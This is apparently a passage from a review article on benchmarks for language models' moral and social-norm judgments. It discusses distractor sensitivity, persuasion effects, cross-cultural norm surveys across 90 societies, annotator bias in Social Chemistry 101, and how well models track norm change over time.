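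If each option matches only one other, a model that repeated the panel's list exactly would get 0.5 for stated agreement, and every extra suggestion lowers the score. This might penalise thorough models, and could partly explain why a small Mistral model with 24 billion parameters agreed with the panel more than GPT-5 did. Kostiuk and colleagues also note that the guests may avoid controversial opinions on air. One advantage of the programme is that models are less likely to have trained on it, because it exists mainly as audio.

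A short rule also gives the model only the relevant facts, such as the three in "Punching a friend who stole from me." *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy et al., 2026) tested whether six models could find the relevant facts for themselves. It gave them 12 published scenarios, three of them from Moral Stories, and then 12 new ones with irrelevant details and less moral language. In each experiment, nearly 600 people who were not experts in ethics compared pairs of answers.

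On the published scenarios, no model did significantly worse than the human answers on any of the five skills tested, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four. On the new scenarios, three models did significantly worse than the human answers at identifying what mattered morally. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, and its score implies it would beat a human answer about 41% of the time. GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 did about as well as people.

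Kilov and colleagues added irrelevant details and used scenarios the models hadn't seen before at the same time, so either change or both could have caused the decline. The human standard was also higher than a typical person's performance, because the researchers picked the best of several people's answers to each scenario. The models date from 2024 and early 2025. Still, testing them only on the published scenarios would have made them look much better.

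Kilov and colleagues also object to measuring moral skill by how well a system predicts people's verdicts. They argue that a system which perfectly predicted people's answers to maths questions would reproduce their mistakes, and nobody would call it good at maths. Like the critique by Talat and colleagues, this objection applies to the corpora only as a standard of right and wrong.

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) added distractions, such as a passage about a foul smell or a pleasant picnic, to existing tests. On a test that used 500 situations from the Commonsense Norm Bank, unpleasant passages raised the probability that Qwen3 4B would call an action wrong by more than 20% on average. Compared with a neutral passage, the rise was somewhat over 15%, so part of the effect came from adding any text at all. On a different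 test with clear-cut choices, unpleasant passages lowered Llama 3.2 3B's probability of choosing the moral action by more than 30%.

GPT-4.1 showed no significant change on the Norm Bank items, so this may be mainly a weakness of small models. But a benchmark made only of short, clean items would miss it. The Norm Bank is useful here as a source of test items, and its human labels aren't needed because the test compares a model's answers with and without the smell.

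A model's verdict can also change under pressure. In a small test, Huang, Kwak and An tried to persuade two open models to change their judgments. When they appealed to authority, the models revised their position at least partly in 95% to 100% of cases. The same paper describes MoReBench, a benchmark that scores the reasoning behind a verdict against 23,018 criteria that experts wrote for 1,000 dilemmas.

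All of these tests have a model judge or advise. *ABHBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) has it act instead, by playing an android in scenes from the video game *Detroit: Become Human*. The model sees screenshots and dialogue, keeps a memory of the story, and chooses what to do next. Nine of the 12 models behaved significantly differently in the game than in a text-only version of the same dilemma.

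Small changes to a dilemma also had large effects. GPT-4.1 always chose to sacrifice an android to save a human, but it chose to kill another android for information vital to human safety only 5.1% of the time. A rule about putting human life first would apply to both cases but correctly predict the model's usual choice only in the first.

A fuller scenario still has to be judged against a standard, and the standard used here is easy to dispute. Shooting the android counts as *harmless* behaviour because the information could protect people. Three of the researchers assigned these ratings and agreed closely, whereas 50 people labelled each of the 400 rules.

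## Whether models know how norms differ between societies and over time

Fifty crowdworkers from one country can't supply a standard for people in another country or for people twenty years earlier. A model might be able to, because its training text comes from many places and periods. But the studies in which models predicted everyday norms well were about the United States today, so they don't show whether models can do this.

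### A survey of 90 societies

Eriksson and colleagues compared four models with the Global Study of Everyday Norms, for which 25,422 people answered questionnaires in 41 translations in 2023 and 2024. The survey pairs 15 behaviours, such as arguing, singing and eating, with 10 situations, such as a funeral, a job interview and a bus. Participants rated the resulting scenarios from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate). The models had to estimate each society's average rating for each of the 150 scenarios.

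A model can make two separate mistakes here. It can get the size of the differences between societies wrong, or it can get their pattern wrong, meaning which societies are stricter and which are more relaxed. The following ratings of a single scenario are invented:

| | Society A | Society B | Society C | Size ratio | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | −1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | | |
| Model 1 | −0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
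| Model 2 | 0.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Model 3 | 0.0 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The size ratio is the standard deviation of the model's estimates across societies, divided by the standard deviation of the survey averages. Model 1 puts the societies in the right order but too close together. Model 2 spreads them out correctly but mixes up A and B. Model 3 does both things wrong, and the real models resemble it:

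| Model | Average size ratio | Average correlation | Respondents it beat in an average society |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 58% |

The last column is the share of people whose own ratings were further from their society's averages than the model's estimates were. It doesn't rank the models fairly, because only two of the four reasoned before answering.

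Survey averages contain some chance error, since a typical one is based on 54 ratings, but correcting for this raises the correlations only to between 0.26 and 0.40. The samples are a bigger worry, because they were not representative and about 70% of the participants in an average society were students. But the students' averages were almost identical to those of the full samples, and asking GPT-5 specifically about students raised its correlation only from 0.28 to 0.30.

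The study didn't ask people to estimate the norms of societies other than their own, so its results don't show that models know less about foreign norms than people do. Most Swedes would probably do badly at guessing how Vietnamese people feel about bargaining in a library.

### Accurate about each society, inaccurate about the differences

Claude Opus 4.6 made the smallest errors of the four models within societies, but its answers matched the differences between societies least well. This is possible because norms depend much more on the situation than on the society, as Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) concluded from the same survey in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*. For example, laughing is fine at a party and bad at a funeral almost everywhere.

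Suppose a model knows only the worldwide average for each scenario and gives every society the same answers. If a society's deviations from the worldwide averages are unrelated to those averages, the model's correlation with that society's ratings across scenarios will be

*r* = σ<sub>w</sub> / √(σ<sub>w</sub>² + σ<sub>d</sub>²)

where σ<sub>w</sub> is the spread of the worldwide averages and σ<sub>d</sub> is the spread of the society's deviations. If σ<sub>w</sub> is twice σ<sub>d</sub>, the correlation is 2/√5, or 0.89. The four real models averaged 0.83 to 0.87 on this measure. A high score within a society therefore doesn't show that a model knows anything particular about that society.

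The same reasoning helps explain the excellent results for the United States. A model can do well there by knowing norms that hold almost everywhere, without knowing how Americans differ from Turks. American norms may also be unusually well represented in its training text. GPT-5 beat 99.1% of participants in the American study when it could answer in decimals, but only 55% in an average society in this study, though the two studies used different scenarios and participants.

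Eriksson and colleagues also asked for ratings without naming a society. Three of the models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States, while Claude's were closest to its estimates for Australia, with the United States second. A user who doesn't mention a country therefore gets something close to the model's estimate of American norms. That estimate isn't especially accurate, because the United States ranked between 4th and 24th of the 90 societies, depending on the model, in how closely its actual ratings matched the model's default answers.

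Errors within societies were smaller in more developed countries. Most of this apparent bias towards rich countries, and sometimes all of it, disappeared after accounting for how unusual each country's norms were and how widely its ratings varied across scenarios. More developed countries tended to have less unusual norms and a wider spread of ratings, both of which went with smaller errors.

### Kissing and reading the newspaper

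The models matched the survey much more closely on some behaviours than on others. GPT-5's correlation with the survey averaged 0.62 for kissing, 0.58 for flirting and 0.42 for cursing, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The order was nearly the same for the other models.

The models did best on behaviours that participants called vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more about how societies differ on these behaviours. A travel guide will warn tourists about countries where couples shouldn't kiss in public, but hardly anyone writes down where it's slightly rude to read a newspaper in a restaurant. This explanation is provisional because it rests on only 15 behaviours. If it is right, models lack the dull norms that people leave unstated, and someone would have to ask people about them.

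Prompting in the language of the local survey helped a little. In a test with 16 societies and 30 scenarios, the average correlation rose by 0.04 to 0.12. The estimates also became more spread out, which removed between 22% and 69% of the amount by which the models had underestimated the differences, depending on the model.

But some of the added spread did not match real differences between countries. The researchers prompted the models about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four countries' languages. Using each country's own language brought the estimated differences closer to the real ones for two models but not for the other two. Algeria and Saudi Arabia provide a cleaner test, because participants in both answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the models recovered the differences between these two countries, in English or in Arabic.

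### Whose views Social Chemistry 101 matches

These results are a good reason to collect human judgments from more societies, but not to use the existing English-language corpora, because people living in the United States wrote nearly all of them.

NormBank's conditions can include the country where something happens, which seems to make it a partial exception, but the people who filled in that field were also in the United States. Ziems and colleagues intended the field as a stand-in for regional culture, and a worker who had lived abroad could use it well. When a worker hadn't, an entry about Cambodia records what an American supposes about Cambodians, which is also what a model tends to provide.

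Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *NLPositionality*, measured whose views Social Chemistry 101 matches. They chose 300 of its situations, favouring ones on which people might disagree, and had 612 volunteers on a website for online experiments rate how acceptable they were. They then calculated the correlation between each group's average ratings and the corpus's labels, and did the same for GPT-4's answers. The table groups the volunteers by the country where they had lived longest:

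| Region | Ratings | Correlation with Social Chemistry 101 | Correlation with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking | 8,289 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Confucian | 528 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Baltic | 140 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Protestant Europe | 706 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Catholic Europe | 452 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| West and South Asia | 413 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Orthodox Europe | 426 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| African and Islamic | 316 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
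| Latin America | 281 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

The corpus also matched people with a college education (0.74) better than people who had not reached high school (0.56), and people in their twenties (0.74) better than people in their forties (0.62). Santy and colleagues conclude that the corpus leans towards young, educated, white people from English-speaking countries.

The regional gaps are hard to interpret because some regions supplied far more ratings than others. English-speaking countries supplied about 28 ratings per situation, while Latin America supplied fewer than one. Suppose ratings from two people in the same region typically correlate at 0.5, and each region's true average correlates with the corpus at 0.78. A region with 28 ratings per situation would then correlate with the corpus at about 0.77, but a region with one rating per situation would correlate at only 0.55. Much of the gap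 between English-speaking countries and Latin America could therefore be noise. Too few ratings can't explain the whole ranking, though, because the Baltic countries had the fewest of all and still came third.

GPT-4's correlations were highest and lowest in the same regions as Social Chemistry 101's, which matters more for the corpora. If a newer model also leans American, testing it against the corpus won't reveal this, because the corpus's labels lean the same way.

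Later work has found that models resemble some groups of people more than others, though not always the same ones. In their study of the 400 heavily labelled rules, Galarnyk and colleagues found that models leaned towards younger adults. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) studies content moderation, where people label offensive posts. On three of the datasets it uses, models were furthest from men aged 18 to 30 in sub-Saharan Africa and closest to women aged 30 to 50 in Oceania. On a fourth, the closest groups varied by model. These findings may not carry over to manners, but they are a reason not to expect one fixed "Western" viewpoint.

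Another response is to record more about the people who supply the labels. *Label from Somewhere* (2026) describes an experiment in which crowdworkers explained how their background and experiences affected their answers. Their explanations revealed doubts and changes of perspective that a form asking for age and gender would miss. The task also placed emotional demands on the workers and made them less anonymous. For a rule such as "It's wrong to be a tattle-tale", a note that the worker was thinking of a younger brother would be more useful to a later reader than the worker's income bracket.

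Recruiting people elsewhere is difficult. In the study of film plots, Liu and colleagues relied mainly on a platform whose workers live in English-speaking countries, so most of their Chinese, Indian and Iranian writers were emigrants. The 90-society survey used local researchers instead, but had to omit kissing in Saudi Arabia and both kissing and flirting in Kuwait to comply with local ethics reviews. Models did best on those two behaviours, so in this case a model might be a useful source where researchers can't ask people.

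### What changed in twenty years

The corpora are also getting old, and Ziems and colleagues could not say how quickly NormBank would go out of date. The 90-society survey gives some idea, because it repeated questions from a study that the psychologist Michele Gelfand and her colleagues had carried out between 2000 and 2003. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues compared the two sets of ratings for 12 behaviours in 22 societies:

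| Behaviour | Average change, on the scale from −2.5 to +2.5 | Societies where it became more acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Crying | +0.56 | 100% |
| Listening to music on headphones | +0.48 | 95.5% |
| Eating | +0.28 | 86.4% |
| Reading a newspaper | +0.20 | 90.9% |
| Cursing | +0.09 | 59.1% |
| Kissing | −0.07 | 36.4% |
| Arguing | −0.31 | 13.6% |
| Flirting | −0.34 | 18.2% |

For the other four behaviours (laughing, talking, singing and bargaining), the average change was under 0.2. Most behaviours that people considered wrong in 2000 were still considered wrong in 2023, and the changes were small but consistent across societies.

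The changes were also hard to predict. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues had expected vulgar behaviours to become more acceptable as societies grew more individualistic, but on average they became less acceptable. After seeing the results, the researchers suggested that people may have become more sensitive to giving offence. With only two surveys, they also can't tell whether the changes were gradual or sudden.

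### Asking models about 2003

If models could describe the norms of an earlier year, nobody would need an old corpus to know what people thought then. Eriksson and colleagues tested this by asking the four models to estimate average ratings today and twenty years ago for the 120 scenarios and 26 societies included in both surveys. They compared the models' estimated changes with the changes between the surveys.

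| Model | Right direction | Correlation with measured change | The same, without headphones |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52% | 0.24 | −0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 0.00 | −0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 0.46 | 0.35 |

Only Gemini did better than always answering that a behaviour had become more acceptable, which would have been right 56% of the time. The answers from GPT-5 and Claude seem to reflect little knowledge of change beyond headphones becoming normal. Gemini's answers reflected some knowledge of the direction of change, but it estimated only about a quarter of a point for each point of measured change.

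The measured changes are not perfectly reliable, since the two surveys used different participants and somewhat different questionnaires. That makes the test harder for every model, but it doesn't explain why three of them succeeded only on the one change that would be obvious to anyone who has taken a train since 2005.

Models do somewhat better on broad values, for which there are more surveys. *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) used 408 questions that surveys had repeated in the same countries between 1985 and 2022. In France, for example, 46.5% of people agreed in 2010 that the environment was getting too much attention compared with jobs and the cost of living, but only 17.4% agreed in 2020. Six models estimated what share of people gave each answer in an older and a newer year.

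Where opinion had changed noticeably between two surveys, a model's estimate for the earlier date should have been closer to the earlier survey, and its estimate for the later date closer to the later one. This happened in only 9% to 15% of cases. In 80% to 87%, both estimates were closer to the same survey. For the larger shifts, the models usually got the direction of change right on family and personal priorities (82% to 94% of cases), but only about half the time on democracy and inequality.

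When the prompt gave no year, the models' answers were closest to the newest survey in 46% to 48% of cases. Saha and colleagues present this as evidence that models often describe an earlier period. It also shows some preference for the present, because many questions had more than two survey years, so a model with no preference would match the newest less than half the time. Adding the year to the prompt made the estimates worse about as often as it made them better.

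*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) reports a similar result for newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It maps 40 countries on two axes, one from traditional to secular values and the other from a concern with security to a concern with self-expression. The models put most countries near their latest surveyed position but lagged several years behind it. They showed only part of the movement since about 1999, added movement where there had been little, and rarely showed a country reversing direction when it had done so.

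Neither project covers everyday manners. Attitudes to religion or abortion can change faster than views on eating in a library, and people write about them far more. If models struggle to date well-documented changes, it isn't surprising that they missed the change in attitudes to crying.

### An old corpus as a guide and as a baseline

The measured changes in norms suggest that most of Social Chemistry 101 still describes what is polite in the United States today. Norms around crying changed the most, and at a steady rate they would have shifted by only about 0.16 points in the six years since the corpus was finished.

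The exceptions are likely to involve new habits and technology, as headphones did. A corpus from 2020 can't include a rule about whether it's rude to send a condolence letter that a chatbot wrote. Norms can also change suddenly, even after two decades of slow change. Workers finished Social Chemistry 101 in May 2020, a few months into a pandemic that had upset ordinary rules about shaking hands and visiting relatives. Most of the rules they wrote presumably describe life before the pandemic.

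A current model could replace an old corpus as a guide to norms and would cover chatbots, but some of its answers may also be out of date. Readers know how old a corpus is, whereas a model's answers are undated, so readers can't tell which ones are old.

An old corpus can also serve as a baseline for measuring change. Gelfand's survey was valuable to Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues because it was more than 20 years old when they used it. They could not have relied on people in 2023 to report what they had thought in 2003. They could not have relied on the models either, since three of the four did no better than chance once headphones were left out, and Gemini greatly underestimated the changes.

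Gelfand's survey is better suited than Social Chemistry 101 to measuring how norms differ between societies and over time, because it asked at least 111 people in each society the same questions. Social Chemistry 101's workers chose what to write about, so a new group would write different rules even if no norm had changed. Comparing the old and new rules would mix up changes in norms with differences between writers.

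The 400 rules with 50 labels each are more promising, because researchers could ask new workers the same question about each rule. They would need workers of similar ages and backgrounds to the original ones, and would have to make sure that the answers didn't come from chatbots. Even then, a change in any single rule would be hard to detect. If people's ratings of a behaviour on the survey's scale have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the average of 50 ratings has a standard error of 0.21. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of 0.30, nearly twice the six-year change expected for crying. Researchers would have a better chance of detecting a change if they compared whole groups of rules, such as all those about crying or showing emotion.

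NormBank could also serve as a baseline for measuring changes in norms. Its fields specify the setting and the people involved, so a researcher could ask again about exactly the same situation, such as one involving a barista and a cup of coffee. It will be more useful for this later, since norms are likely to have changed little since 2022.

Both corpora can provide a baseline only for the United States. The nearest equivalent for other societies is the 2023–2024 survey, which covers 90 societies but only 15 behaviours, far fewer than the corpora do. A researcher in 2045 will be able to look up how people in those societies felt about singing on a bus, but not how they felt about a dinner guest who brought an uninvited friend.
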